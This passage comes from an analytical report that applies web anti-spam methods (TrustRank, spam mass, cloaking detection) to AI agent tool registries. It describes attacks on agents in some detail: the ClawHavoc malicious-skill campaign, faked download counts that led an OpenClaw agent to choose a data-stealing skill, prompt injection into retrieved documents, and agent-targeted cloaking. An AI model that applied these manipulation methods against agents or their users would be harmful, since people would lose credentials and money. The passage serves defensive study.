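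The improvement was mostly at the top of the ranking. Across the ten highest TrustRank bands, 86% of the sampled sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and those bands held only 55% of the good sites. One of the researchers judged all the sampled sites. The result was still useful for a search engine, since few people look beyond the first results, but TrustRank did much less to sort the rest of the web. About 43% of the sites had no incoming links, so they all got a trust score of zero, good or bad.

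The link farm does much worse under TrustRank. Its pages aren't seeds, so they no longer receive a minimum score, and the second part of the farm formula disappears:

$$t=\frac{L}{1-c^2}\approx 3.6\,L$$

$L$ is now the trust that leaks in from outside. If none does, the target scores zero however many pages the spammer makes. If some does, the farm can still multiply it by up to 3.6, but one extra page that exchanges links with the target does this as well as a thousand. The spammer therefore gains most by tricking a trusted site into linking to the farm. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe one way to do this, called a honey pot, which is a set of useful pages, such as copies of technical manuals, with hidden links to spam. People link to the manuals in good faith, and the hidden links pass the trust on to the spam.

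A related measure from 2006, spam mass, compares the two kinds of score. It estimates how much of a page's PageRank comes from spam:

$$m=1-\frac{p_{\text{good}}}{p}$$

Here $p_{\text{good}}$ is the part of the score $p$ that comes from good pages. The isolated farm's target has a spam mass of 1. With the message-board link, $360/N$ of the target's $820/N$ score comes from a good page, so its spam mass is about 0.56. But an engine has only a partial list of good pages, so an honest page in a part of the web that the list covers poorly will also seem to have a high spam mass.

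### Who gets to be a seed?

Topics with more seed sites get more trust. If 90 of 100 seeds are sports sites, they supply 90% of the trust. A spam page that tricks one sports site into linking to it may then outrank a legitimate page about image processing. *Topical TrustRank* (Wu, Goel and Davison, 2006) addresses this by calculating trust separately for each topic and adding up the results.

They tested it on about 350,000 Swiss sites, including 3,589 that a Swiss search engine had labelled as spam. Their 20,005 seeds came from a web directory. The table shows how many of the known spam sites remained in the top ten of 20 bands.

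| Ranking method | Spam sites in the top ten bands |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| TrustRank by topic | 42 |
| TrustRank by topic, with four refinements | 33 |

When Wu and colleagues split the seeds into random groups instead of topics, between 46 and 74 spam sites remained, so the topics seem to have helped. The figure of 33 probably makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose refinements after trying them on the same sites. One drawback of adding up topics is that it lifts spam in small communities along with the honest pages there.

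TrustRank removed only about a third of the spam from the top bands in this test, a much weaker result than on AltaVista. Seed quality may be part of the reason. At least 95 of the 20,005 directory sites were themselves labelled as spam, and nobody can vet 20,000 sites as carefully as 178. A large seed set also doesn't guarantee wide coverage. In a 2001 crawl of 65 million pages, about 80% of the pages received no trust from the 194,000 seed pages.

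### Nofollow, Penguin and the weight of links today

Search companies also tried to limit which links pass on trust. The nofollow label, introduced in 2005, tells engines to give a link no credit, but it works only if site owners use it. Google wants sites to label paid links, but a site that sells them has a good reason not to, because a buyer who wants a higher rank is paying for the credit that the label removes. Since 2019 Google has treated nofollow as a hint rather than a command, and has offered separate labels for sponsored links and for links that users post.

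PageRank and TrustRank don't lower a page's score for linking to spam, so they do little to discourage selling links. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) finds the same gap in most later trust models, where participants may face little penalty for misleading endorsements. It argues for sending negative feedback backwards along the links to whoever made them.

Google's Penguin update of April 2012 demoted sites that appeared to have manipulated their incoming links or stuffed their pages with keywords, and affected about 3% of searches in English. People could then harm a competitor by pointing obviously fake links at its site. Later that year Google added a tool that let site owners disown links. Since 2016 Penguin has run continuously and has mostly ignored spam links instead of demoting the whole site. A tool registry would be wise to ignore fake endorsements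 from the start instead of demoting the tools that receive them, because developers can't control who endorses their tools.

Google doesn't publish how much weight it gives to links, but that weight has clearly fallen. In 2016 a Google employee named links as one of the three most important ranking signals. In 2023 another, Gary Illyes, said they hadn't been in the top three for some time. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025), a proposal for ranking AI agents, notes that modern engines no longer rely on PageRank in its original form and now feed many signals into machine-learned models.

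What remains of PageRank at Google seems to have moved towards TrustRank. Notes from an interview with a Google engineer, made public in the US antitrust case in 2025, describe PageRank as a measure of distance from a known good source and one input to a page's quality score.

### Why the starting point matters

Theory gives a reason to expect this shift. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation system can fully resist Sybil attacks, such as ToolFlood's fake listings. Traupman explains that a system is symmetric if reputations depend only on the pattern of connections, not on the names attached to them.

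A symmetric system is vulnerable because an attacker could copy the whole network, with a fake identity in place of every real one. The copy of the most trusted member has the same pattern of connections as the original, so the system has to give both the same score, and the attacker then controls an identity that ties for first place.

PageRank is symmetric because its random jumps treat all pages alike. Copying the web would be extremely expensive, which is one reason PageRank stayed useful for as long as it did. A registry is much smaller, and a script could copy the listings of all 124,267 MCP servers in the first section, along with the connections between them.

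An asymmetric system measures reputation from a particular starting point, such as a seed or the person asking, which an attacker can't copy. Cheng and Friedman showed that some asymmetric systems resist fake identities. One well-known approach treats connections as pipes of limited capacity and scores a target by the maximum flow that can reach it from the starting point. An attacker's identities all lie beyond the few pipes that lead from honest members to the attacker, so adding more identities doesn't increase the flow. TrustRank is asymmetric but not fully resistant, since two colluding pages can multiply the trust they receive.

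Resistance also depends on what the attacker wants. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose members do work for one another, such as file-sharing networks, and concluded that reputation there has to meet stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's. Every asymmetric system also needs somebody to choose the starting point, which gives that person considerable power over who gets found.

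### Dependencies between skills

A substitute for links would need to be hard to fake, become available for new tools reasonably soon, and give some indication of quality. Software dependencies look promising, because a developer who builds on someone else's work has presumably found it useful.

*Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mapped the dependencies of 1.43 million skills. Only 8.92% depended directly on another skill, while 22.25% used an external service such as an MCP server. Just 20 skills received 14% of the links between skills. Most skills would therefore have no incoming links, like many sites in the AltaVista test, and new skills would be the least likely to have any.

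Dependencies are easy to fake. Fewer than 2% of skills have a formal field that could declare a dependency, so Jia and colleagues had to infer most of them from instructions and code. A spammer could write a thousand throwaway skills that each tell the agent to load the same target. It may also be unclear which skill a dependency refers to, because 58.73% of skills share their name with at least one other, and nearly all of those namesakes have different contents.

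A filter that looked for tightly linked groups would catch many honest developers. Of the skills with dependencies, 30% led to at least one skill in a closed loop. One suite on Bitcoin custody contains 140 skills that refer to one another. A filter that checks only links could hardly distinguish it from a link farm, but the skills have a reason to be linked because they cover different parts of the same subject.

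Dependencies are some evidence of quality, but they favour building blocks over finished products. For example, 1,495 skills directly require rimraf, a software package that deletes files, and another 5,160 inherit it through other skills. Rimraf is important for that reason, but that doesn't make it the right choice for a user's request.

Some evidence suggests that good skills seldom lead to bad ones, which TrustRank would require. Jia and colleagues found 194 skills connected to publicly reported malware, only 26 of them solely through a dependency. The list of known malware is surely incomplete, though.

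The nearest thing to PageRank for tools is in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), which scores each tool by how many important tools rely on it. The paper uses these scores to weight mistakes when evaluating an agent's plan, but not to choose among competing tools, so whether they would help with that choice is still an open question.

### Endorsements by known organisations

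A list kept by a trusted organisation is harder to fake, since an attacker has to get past whoever maintains it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) takes 841 MCP servers from the protocol's official repository and 781 from the most-starred community list. Even with no overlap, these would be only about 1.3% of the servers that Tang and colleagues counted. Such lists are also slow to add new tools, because a person has to look at each one.

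A listing is often better evidence of who made a tool than of how good it is. Knowing that a company's own developers wrote the server for its product is useful, especially because anyone can copy a tool's name. But an agent can't determine from this whether that server gives better answers than an independent one.

The lists could serve as seeds, since TrustRank used only 178. But trust has to spread from a seed through its links, and tools don't normally link to other tools. A university's website routinely links to hundreds of other sites, whereas a weather tool's listing has no natural place to recommend a rival or even a calendar tool. Skills would suit this approach better because their instructions often name the services they use. A registry could also let vetted developers endorse other people's tools, but it would have to give them a reason to do so and penalize those who sell endorsements.

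### Calls from one agent to another

Agents reveal a preference whenever they call a tool or another agent. Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose a system called AgentRank-UC that ranks agents by these calls. It calculates one PageRank-style score from how often agents call each other and another from how well the calls turn out, then multiplies the two with adjustable weights. Unlike links on the web, the calls aren't public, because only the two parties to a call know about it. Krishanamachari and Rajesh therefore propose that callers publish signed summaries of their calls and that the marketplace audit between 1% and 5% of them.

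Krishanamachari and Rajesh report that the system resisted fake identities in simulations, and they prove a limit on what a colluding group can gain. The limit on the usage score is loose:

$$x_S\le \alpha+(1-\alpha)\,v_S$$

$x_S$ is the group's share of the total usage score, $\alpha$ is the damping factor, and $v_S$ is the group's share of the minimum scores the system assigns. If $\alpha$ is 0.85 and the group has 1% of the minimum scores, the formula guarantees only that the group gets at most about 85% of the total usage score.

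A group that nobody else calls does far worse than that, ending up with exactly $v_S$. But if every account gets the same minimum, 1,000 fake agents in a marketplace of 10,000 get 10% of the usage score just by calling one another, much as pages in a link farm gain rank by linking to one another. The score for results is meant to correct this, but the proof assumes that colluders can't improve that score, and fake callers could report that every call went perfectly. The audits would then have to catch them.

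The minimum gives new agents some chance of being found. Removing it would defeat the fake accounts but also make every honest newcomer invisible. The alternative is to give it only to agents whose identity someone has verified, which amounts to choosing seeds.

*The Trust Fabric* (2025) applies a version of PageRank to trust between agents and presents it as more robust to Sybil attacks. The starting scores can be equal or chosen for the application. If they are equal, the system is symmetric and Cheng and Friedman's result applies. *TrustFlow* (2026) proposes reputation that varies by topic, much as Wu and colleagues did for websites.

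### Payments as links

Payments are harder to fake than calls, provided the money goes to someone else. Many agents now pay for services through x402, a protocol in which a server replies to a request with a price and the agent sends a small payment, usually in a dollar-pegged digital currency. The payments appear on public blockchains, so anyone can build a graph from them.

*Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) turns this graph into a ranking called TraceRank. It starts with accounts that have already earned a reputation, for instance through successful trading or social media, and passes their reputation on to the services they pay. In the paper's example, a spam service offers a giveaway and attracts 10,000 new accounts that pay $1 each, while a background-check service has 50 reputable customers who pay $5,000 in total. The spam service would rank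 first by number of customers or by total paid, but TraceRank gives it a score of zero because its customers have no reputation to pass on.

Shi and Joo left testing to future work. In their published formula, the reputation a service receives is a weighted average of its customers' reputations, not a sum. One reputable customer therefore counts as much as fifty with the same reputation, so a spammer needs to fool only one. Averaging also lets people lower a competitor's score. If the 50 customers paid $100 each, about 330 payments of $1 from new accounts would halve the background-check service's score. The service would keep the $330, but that might not make up for its lost ranking.

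In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) carried out the first large test of treating payments as links. They work at Circle, which issues the most widely used currency on x402. Their data cover 66 million payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers between March and August 2026. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

They began with what each kind of fake payment would cost an attacker:

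| Payment | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| From the attacker's account to the attacker's own service | The network fee |
| From the attacker's account to an honest service | The full amount plus the fee |
| From an honest buyer to any service | Impossible to fake |

Anduin therefore rates services separately for each buyer, starting from the providers that buyer has already paid. Suppose an agent has paid a mapping service $10, and another buyer has paid the same mapping service $4 and a weather service $6. Through that route, the weather service gets a rating of $4, the smallest of the three amounts. To get the same rating for a fake weather service, an attacker could pay it $6 from a fake account and lose only a fee, but that account would also have to pay the honest mapping service $4.

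In the strictest version, no rating can exceed what the buyer has spent with known providers. This gives the strongest protection but leaves many services tied at the maximum. Ramji and colleagues also designed two looser versions that separate services better. They tested how well each version predicted the next new provider a buyer would pay. The best version ranked that provider first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when they ranked providers by number of customers.

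In data on 813 buyers, manipulating this version cost an attacker 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. The sums are still small, though. The average buyer spent about $37 over the five months, and 20% of that is around $7.50. An attacker who sells fake weather forecasts might not recover that, but one who wants access to a mailbox would hardly notice it.

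The guarantee also depends on the buyer never having paid the attacker. As with a honey pot, an attacker could offer a cheap service that works well, wait for agents to use it, and then exploit its place among their known providers. Newcomers also face the usual cold-start problem, because an agent that hasn't paid anyone has no ratings to consult, and a service without customers can't be rated.

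It is less clear that payments signal quality. They could predict what a buyer will choose next without predicting what will serve the buyer well. People who link to a website have usually looked at it first, but an agent may pay for a service because it was described as the best or listed first. If many agents run on the same few models, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and their payments will look like broad agreement. A rating based on those payments would then spread the effect of the original manipulation to agents that never saw the description.

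## What happens when reputation is bought, borrowed or faked?

Reputation stops being good evidence once people can trade it or make it up. Spammers who couldn't earn trust on the web bought lapsed domains, broke into respected sites or paid to publish on them. Faking reputation has been easier still in skill registries. Until March 2026, anyone could raise a skill's download count on ClawHub to any number with a simple command. Registries can make faking harder, but most ways of doing so also hold back honest newcomers.

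### Old domains and rented pages

TrustRank made extra farm pages almost worthless, so a spammer has to get trust from outside the farm. Links point to a web address, and the address can change owners. When a charity closes and its domain lapses, the universities and newspapers that linked to it rarely remove their links. A spammer who buys the domain immediately gets all the trust those links pass on, and can replace the charity's pages with casino reviews.

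Other spammers break into a site that runs outdated software and add pages or hidden links, which the owner may not notice for months. Renting a site's reputation is less trouble. For example, a newspaper lets an outside company publish coupons or loan reviews on its site. The pages rank well because of the newspaper's reputation, and the newspaper and the company share the income.

Google announced rules against buying and renting reputation in March 2024. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Report Spam Tool Adds Site Reputation & Expired Domains Abuse* (2024) gives the wording. Expired domain abuse means buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to manipulate rankings, with content of little or no value to users. Site reputation abuse meant publishing third-party pages with little or no oversight by the host site, to exploit that site's ranking signals. Google began enforcing the site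 reputation rule that May, at first only through manual actions, in which staff review a site and penalise it.

The wording about oversight meant a newspaper could avoid the rule by putting an editor in charge of its coupon pages. Google closed this loophole in November 2024, and third-party content that exploits a site's ranking now breaks the rule no matter how closely the site supervises it. Publishers see such pages as a normal source of income, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the policy treats publishers unfairly.

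Each of these methods has a counterpart in skill registries:

| On the web | In a skill registry |
|---|---|
| Break into a respected site | Take over a developer's account |
| Buy an expired domain | Claim an abandoned name or host that skills still use |
| Publish on a trusted site | Get a skill accepted into a trusted collection |

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen account is especially useful to an attacker because the malicious version reaches existing users as a routine update. Abandoned hosts seem to be less common. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another large marketplace, skillsmp. Of the 2,871 that relied on outside software, 75 used a host that a stranger might be able to take over.

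In June 2026, researchers at Air Security tested the third-party route with a skill of their own. They submitted it to an open-source community repository, whose maintainers reviewed and accepted it, and then advertised it on Instagram. According to Li and colleagues, this gave them control of more than 26,000 agents. The skill's files contained nothing malicious, but they sent the agent to a web page that the researchers could change later. Because the researchers also advertised the skill, it is hard to know how many users trusted it because of the repository's reputation.

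### ClawHavoc

The attackers behind ClawHavoc, a campaign that hit ClawHub in early 2026, could publish there without an established reputation. Publishing required only one file of instructions and a GitHub account at least a week old.

Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report by the response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. The skill posed as a trading bot for the betting site Polymarket. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu. Koi Security, another security company, disclosed the campaign the next day. Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12% (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). All but six seemed to belong to the same campaign.

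The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for or mistype. Koi Security found 29 imitations of ClawHub's own name, such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub". The attackers disguised another 111 skills as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube utilities. Many were near-copies whose names differed only in a random ending, like "google-workspace-2z5dp".

Most of these skills contained no harmful code. They came with professional-looking documentation, sometimes 500 to 700 lines of it, which Antiy CERT thinks AI probably wrote. The documentation had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install a helper program first. Windows users got a GitHub link to a password-protected archive, which antivirus software couldn't scan. Mac users got a command to paste into their terminal. It installed Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords and cryptocurrency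 wallets.

A skill called rankaj, which Koi Security treats as separate from the main campaign, posed as a weather assistant. It fetched data from a real weather service, so an agent that judged it by its forecasts would have found nothing wrong. But it also sent the attacker a file holding the user's keys for paid AI services.

By 5 February, Antiy CERT had counted at least 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history, from twelve accounts, two of which had published 90% of the packages. Koi Security's count reached 824 on 16 February, when ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills. The totals differ partly because Antiy CERT included packages that ClawHub had already removed.

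According to the security company Authmind, whose findings Li and colleagues cite, the attackers also inflated download counts and ratings, and one malicious skill reached the top of its category. Koi Security's account doesn't include this. Inflated counts and ratings would explain how strangers' skills attracted attention so quickly, but lookalike names and the sheer number of malicious skills might have been enough.

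Nobody knows how many people the campaign harmed. Sixty of the packages were still available on 5 February and showed 14,285 downloads in total, but ClawHub's download counts were unreliable at the time.

### Fake downloads and stars

ClawHub's normal download route limited how fast one internet address could make requests, and it counted at most one download of a skill per hour from the same address or user. But *Hijacking trust*, a report by the identity security company Silverfort, describes another function that raised the download count without these checks. A programmer had left it open to the public, apparently by mistake.

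Silverfort's researchers published a skill that managed Outlook mail and calendars and secretly sent each user's name and domain to the researchers. They then faked more than 20,000 downloads. Within minutes the skill ranked first in its category, and over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities.

They also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. It picked theirs and said that the skill had the highest score. This was apparently a single trial, but the explanation fits the software, which calculates the score partly from downloads. So a fake download count can mislead an agent in two ways, by moving a skill up the list and by giving the model a reason to prefer it.

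ClawHub fixed the flaw within a day of Silverfort's report in March. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had earlier told The Stack that he used a similar flaw to push a test skill with a backdoor past 4,000 downloads. Even on the protected route, an attacker with 100 internet addresses could add 2,400 downloads a day under the hourly rule and reach 20,000 in just over eight days.

ClawHub now also counts installs, at most one per user, according to OpenClaw's documentation. Faking 20,000 installs would therefore take 20,000 accounts. But the count doesn't fall when someone uninstalls a skill, so a skill that thousands of people tried and removed looks as popular as one they kept.

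The marketplace skills.sh also ranks skills by install count, and it removes duplicates every hour. A malicious skill there still accumulated more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. Li and colleagues, who describe the case, list it as an example of ranking manipulation, so some of those installations may be fake.

GitHub stars can also be bought. In a 2024 study, Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's records for accounts that did little except star projects, or that starred the same projects at the same time. They identified about 4.5 million suspected fake stars. Most promoted short-lived malware projects, and any real attention a project gained from fake stars lasted less than two months. That is still enough time to steal from users, since the ClawHavoc attackers published most of their skills within a week.

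Fake accounts can lower a reputation too. After ClawHavoc, ClawHub began to hide any skill that three different users had reported, so three accounts could hide a competitor's skill. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* warns that people who abuse reporting may face action. Owners may be able to appeal, but a small developer could lose several days of traffic first.

### ClawHub and skillsmp

On the ClawHub marketplace, a developer uploads a skill from an account. The other marketplace, skillsmp, automatically imports every public GitHub repository that contains a skill file and has at least two stars, according to findskills.co, a competing directory. If that is right, two free GitHub accounts are enough to get a skill listed there.

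OpenClaw's developer guide, *Publishing*, says that ClawHub keeps each new release out of search until it passes automated security checks. Pandey and colleagues found no documented requirement of this kind, so the rule may be newer than their study. But between February and May, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub's scanners hadn't blocked, including one that was too large for them to process.

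| | ClawHub | skillsmp |
|---|---|---|
| How a skill gets in | Upload from an account | Automatic import from GitHub |
| Security checks | Before listing | At installation |
| Main popularity figure | Downloads | GitHub stars |
| Skills with signs of malice | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| The same, least popular group | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| The same, middle group | 2.9% | 7.4% |
| The same, most popular group | 2.0% | 6.6% |

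Pandey and colleagues calculated these percentages by having a language model read each skill and judge whether it was malicious. About a third of the cases were hacking tools that their authors had published openly. The researchers warn against ranking the marketplaces by these rates, because they sampled the two differently and ClawHub's rate fell from 6.3% to 3.6% when they added more skills.

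Stars did not help identify safe skills. A star normally applies to a whole GitHub repository, so a bad skill in a popular collection would share the collection's stars. In the ClawHub sample, the most downloaded group had fewer suspicious skills than the least downloaded group. But the sample left out ClawHub's most popular skills, and people may be quicker to report a malicious skill that many of them use.

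### Proof of identity

Copying a name is harder when a registry checks who owns it. ClawHub does this for plugins, which are packages that extend OpenClaw. Only an account with the right to publish for OpenClaw can publish a plugin whose name starts with "@openclaw". An organisation that finds someone else using its name can reclaim it with evidence such as control of a web domain or a trademark. ClawHub also refuses topic labels like "official", "verified" and "trusted", although that rule alone doesn't keep such words out of a skill's description.

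A developer can go further and tie a package to one GitHub repository. ClawHub then accepts automated releases from that repository without a stored password-like token, so a thief has no token to steal. Someone who takes over the repository can still publish malware under the real developer's name.

Verified identity lets an agent rule out an impostor, which matters a great deal if the tool handles payments or mail. But it is weak evidence of quality, like a place on a trusted organisation's list. Its main benefit is probably that bans last longer. Li and colleagues note that nothing distinguished the twelve ClawHavoc accounts from honest new publishers beforehand. If ClawHub bans twelve free accounts, their owners can open twelve more, but verified identities are harder to replace. Attackers can get around verification by buying an established developer's account or paying someone to register,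 an option that honest developers who prefer to stay anonymous don't have.

### Waiting periods and deposits

According to an error message listed in a user-written guide on ClawHub, a publisher's GitHub account must be at least 14 days old, up from a week at the time of ClawHavoc. The longer wait would have done little to hinder the attackers, because twelve accounts can reach the minimum age in the same 14 days as one, and each can then publish hundreds of skills.

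Limiting how many skills a new account can publish would have done more. With a limit of ten, publishing the 1,184 packages would have required 119 accounts. But an attacker who can inflate downloads may need only one skill, as Silverfort did.

Suppose a registry required a $20 deposit for each skill and kept the money if the skill proved malicious. Repeating ClawHavoc would cost an attacker up to $23,680 in lost deposits, compared with $500 to $1,000 a month for the malware itself, so flooding a registry with near-identical skills would probably become unprofitable. But an attacker who promoted a single skill the way Silverfort did would lose only $20 for 3,900 runs, or about half a cent per run. That would not deter a thief who expected to find even one cryptocurrency wallet.

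The deposit would be harder on honest developers, because many of them give their skills away. A developer with 20 free skills would have to deposit $400 and trust the registry not to keep it by mistake. If a filter wrongly flagged 2% of honest skills, as in the example in the section on text filters, that developer would lose $8 on average unless an appeal succeeded.

### Letting search rank settle disagreements

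An agent can also inherit trust from a system that has spent decades fighting spam. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use a document's position in search results as evidence of its reliability. They assume that attackers find it harder to place a page near the top than near the bottom. The method works like this:

1. The model answers the user's question from each retrieved document separately.
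2. A second, smaller model compares the answers in pairs and marks those that contradict each other.
3. Software finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another.
4. If several groups are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents.
5. The main model answers the question again from that group alone.

In the researchers' example, an attacker controls two of five documents. Documents 1, 2 and 3 agree, and so do 1, 2 and 5. Both groups have three members, so the system breaks the tie by rank and picks the first, since document 3 ranks above document 5. Rank matters only in a tie, so the system would pick four low-ranked documents that agree over three top-ranked ones.

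The paper proves that this works under certain conditions. Let $k$ be the number of documents, of which the attacker controls at most a fifth, and let $m$ be the number of honest ones. The contradiction detector can make two kinds of error. $\epsilon_1$ is the chance that it sees a contradiction between two honest answers, and $\epsilon_2$ is the chance that it misses one between an honest answer and a planted one. The proof requires

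$$\epsilon_1<\frac{\mu}{m},\qquad \epsilon_2<\frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

where $\mu$ is a constant below 1/2, $\delta$ is a constant below 1, and $e$ is about 2.718. If $k$ is large enough, the chance that the chosen group contains a planted document then shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. With a perfect detector, the method picks exactly the honest documents whenever they are in the majority.

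The condition on $\epsilon_1$ is demanding. With ten documents, eight of them honest, the detector must report a false contradiction less than 6.25% of the time, even in the most lenient case. With fifty documents, the limit is 1.25%. The proof relies on having many documents, but each extra one lowers the error rate the detector is allowed. On standard tests, the detector mislabels about 9% of ordinary pairs of statements and 30% of deliberately difficult ones. Those figures include other kinds of mistake, so they don't show whether it meets the condition.

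The defence did well in experiments, although these used small or older models. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o-mini normally answered 66.6% correctly using ten documents. A prompt injection in the top document cut this to 31.2% without the defence and 59.6% with it. When the injection was in the tenth document, accuracy with the defence was 65.4%. The defence barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

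A version for larger collections gives rank more influence. It draws 20 random pairs from 50 documents, favouring those near the top, and looks for the largest group of pairs whose answers agree. The top document accounts for about 10% of the draws and the fiftieth for 0.06%, so a page planted at the top appears in about four of the 20 pairs, while one at the bottom usually appears in none.

Site reputation abuse directly undermines the method's main assumption. A rented page on a newspaper's site can reach the top without earning its place, and so can a comment on a Reddit thread that already ranks there, as in the WARP attack. The limit of one fifth is also fairly low, since three planted pages among ten results would exceed it.

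The method also requires honest sources to agree. They will probably agree on which car sold best last year, but not on which weather tool is best. If five listings each describe their own tool as the best, the answers all conflict, and the method would choose the listing that the search engine ranked first.

### The cost to newcomers

All these measures favour whoever is already established. A new skill has no downloads, so it ranks low, few people find it, and its count stays low. ReliabilityRAG can put new information at a similar disadvantage. If nine pages give a product's old price and one gives the new price, the system discards the correct page because it contradicts the other nine.

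There is a good case for accepting that drawback. The user usually loses little when an agent overlooks the newest of several hundred weather tools, but one malicious skill can empty a wallet. Most of the ClawHavoc skills were only days old when Koi Security exposed them, so an agent that refused to install anything less than a month old would have avoided nearly all of them. Attackers could adapt by publishing harmless skills early and changing them later, but that takes patience and gives reviewers more time.

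The first objection to strict rules is that they would exclude many honest developers. In the least downloaded group of ClawHub skills that Pandey and colleagues sampled, 4.6% showed signs of malice, so removing the whole group would exclude about 21 apparently harmless skills for each suspicious one. Developers of established tools would also have less reason to improve them or keep prices down. The more a registry rewards age and past popularity, the more an old account is worth to a buyer, just as strict link analysis made expired domains valuable.

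A registry could reserve some requests for newcomers, but they would build a track record slowly. If agents make 1,000 weather requests a day and the registry reserves 5% of them for 295 little-known tools, each tool gets about one request every six days and needs about half a year to collect 30. If a spammer then adds 1,000 fake listings, they take 77% of the reserved requests, unless the registry limits those requests to tools from verified publishers.

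Restricting what a new tool can reach may be a better compromise than restricting who can find it. A weather tool needs a place name and a connection to its data source, but not the user's files. Rankaj could still have returned forecasts without access to the file that held the user's keys.

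## How was cloaking detected, and does the method work for agents?

Researchers detected cloaking by fetching each page twice, once as a search crawler and once as an ordinary browser, and comparing the copies. The method also works for agents that read web pages. In an October 2026 test, popular sites often blocked software that gave an AI agent's name, but seldom showed it different text. Tools are harder to check because they can change after approval or behave well only during testing.

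### Why two fetches aren't enough

Many pages change between visits. A weather page updates the temperature, a news site adds a headline, and advertisements rotate. A difference between the crawler's copy and the browser's copy is therefore weak evidence of cloaking unless we know how much the page normally changes.

Baoning Wu and Brian Davison dealt with this in the *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* by fetching each page as a crawler twice. They flagged a page if

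$$d(B_1,C_1)-d(C_1,C_2)>T$$

Here $B_1$ is the browser's copy, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the crawler's copies, $d$ counts the words that differ between two copies, and $T$ is a threshold. Suppose the two crawler copies of a weather page differ by 12 words. If the browser's copy differs from the crawler's by 15 words, subtracting 12 leaves 3, and the page's ordinary changes probably explain the difference. If it differs by 200 words, ordinary changes don't explain the remaining 188.

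With a threshold of 40 words, this test caught about 67% of the cloaked pages in a set of 250,000, but 42% of the pages it flagged weren't cloaked. A second browser copy helped a great deal because it let Wu and Davison look for words that appeared in both browser copies and neither crawler copy, or the reverse. On 47,170 pages that Google returned for popular searches, this version flagged about 9%, and roughly nine in ten of those were cloaked.

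A page can serve crawlers different text for innocent reasons, such as leaving out advertisements they don't need. Wu and Davison checked 100 of the flagged pages by hand. They judged that 33 were meant to manipulate rankings and 35 were acceptable, and couldn't decide about the other 32. So manipulative cloaking probably affected between 3% and 6% of those search results, not 9%. In *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, they later added a classifier to pick out the deceptive pages from a list of candidates.

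### How sites recognised a crawler

*Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) examined ten cloaking programs obtained from underground forums, priced from $167 to $13,188. The table shows what the six most sophisticated ones checked.

| What the program checks | Sign of a crawler | Programs, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Name given by the visitor's software | "Googlebot" or similar | 6 |
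| Network address | On a list of known crawler addresses | 6 |
| Previous page | Visitor didn't come from a search engine | 6 |
| Owner of the address | Registered to a search company | 4 |
| JavaScript | Visitor's software doesn't run it | 3 |
| Repeat visits | Same address returns within a set time | 2 |
| Order of actions | Visitor doesn't click through in sequence | 2 |

A network address is harder to fake than a name. For $350 a year, a cloaker could subscribe to a list of 54,166 crawler addresses that the seller updated twice a day. Another list covered 51.7 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies.

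In *Cloak and Dagger*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011) argued that comparing the pages a site sends to different visitors could expose cloaking even if the site checks IP addresses. Their crawler visited each page as a searcher who had clicked on a result, as Googlebot, and as someone who had typed in the URL. A site that detects the fake Googlebot may withhold the keyword-stuffed page, but its operator won't want to show the scam to a possible investigator either. The site therefore sends something harmless, which still differs from what the searcher gets.

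In a sample of 20,000 cloaked results, more than half of the sites checked for Google's addresses, and the crawler had caught every one. But the sample seems to have come from pages the crawler had already flagged, so it couldn't show what the crawler had missed. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) still maintained that existing methods couldn't detect cloaking by address.

Invernizzi and colleagues had access to Google's own network, which removed much of this difficulty. They fetched each page three times with each of 11 combinations of software and network. A classifier compared the text, layout, screenshots and network requests, allowing for how much each page varied between fetches with the same combination. It was 95.5% accurate on 94,946 labelled pages, but about four-fifths of those pages were not cloaked. It missed 18% of the cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the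 others.

How much cloaking researchers found depended heavily on where they looked. Wang and colleagues tracked Google's results for five months and found that 9.4% of those for drug searches were cloaked, with 61% cloaked for "viagra 50mg canada". For trending topics, the figure averaged only 1.1% in the spring. Invernizzi and colleagues found cloaking in 11.7% of search results for luxury brands and 4.9% of advertisements related to weight loss and mobile software.

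### PARALLAX: changing only the name

A searcher who clicked on a cloaked result landed on the scam page and could see that something was wrong, but an agent's user sees only the agent's answer. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) therefore built PARALLAX, a system to compare the page an agent receives with the one its user would have seen.

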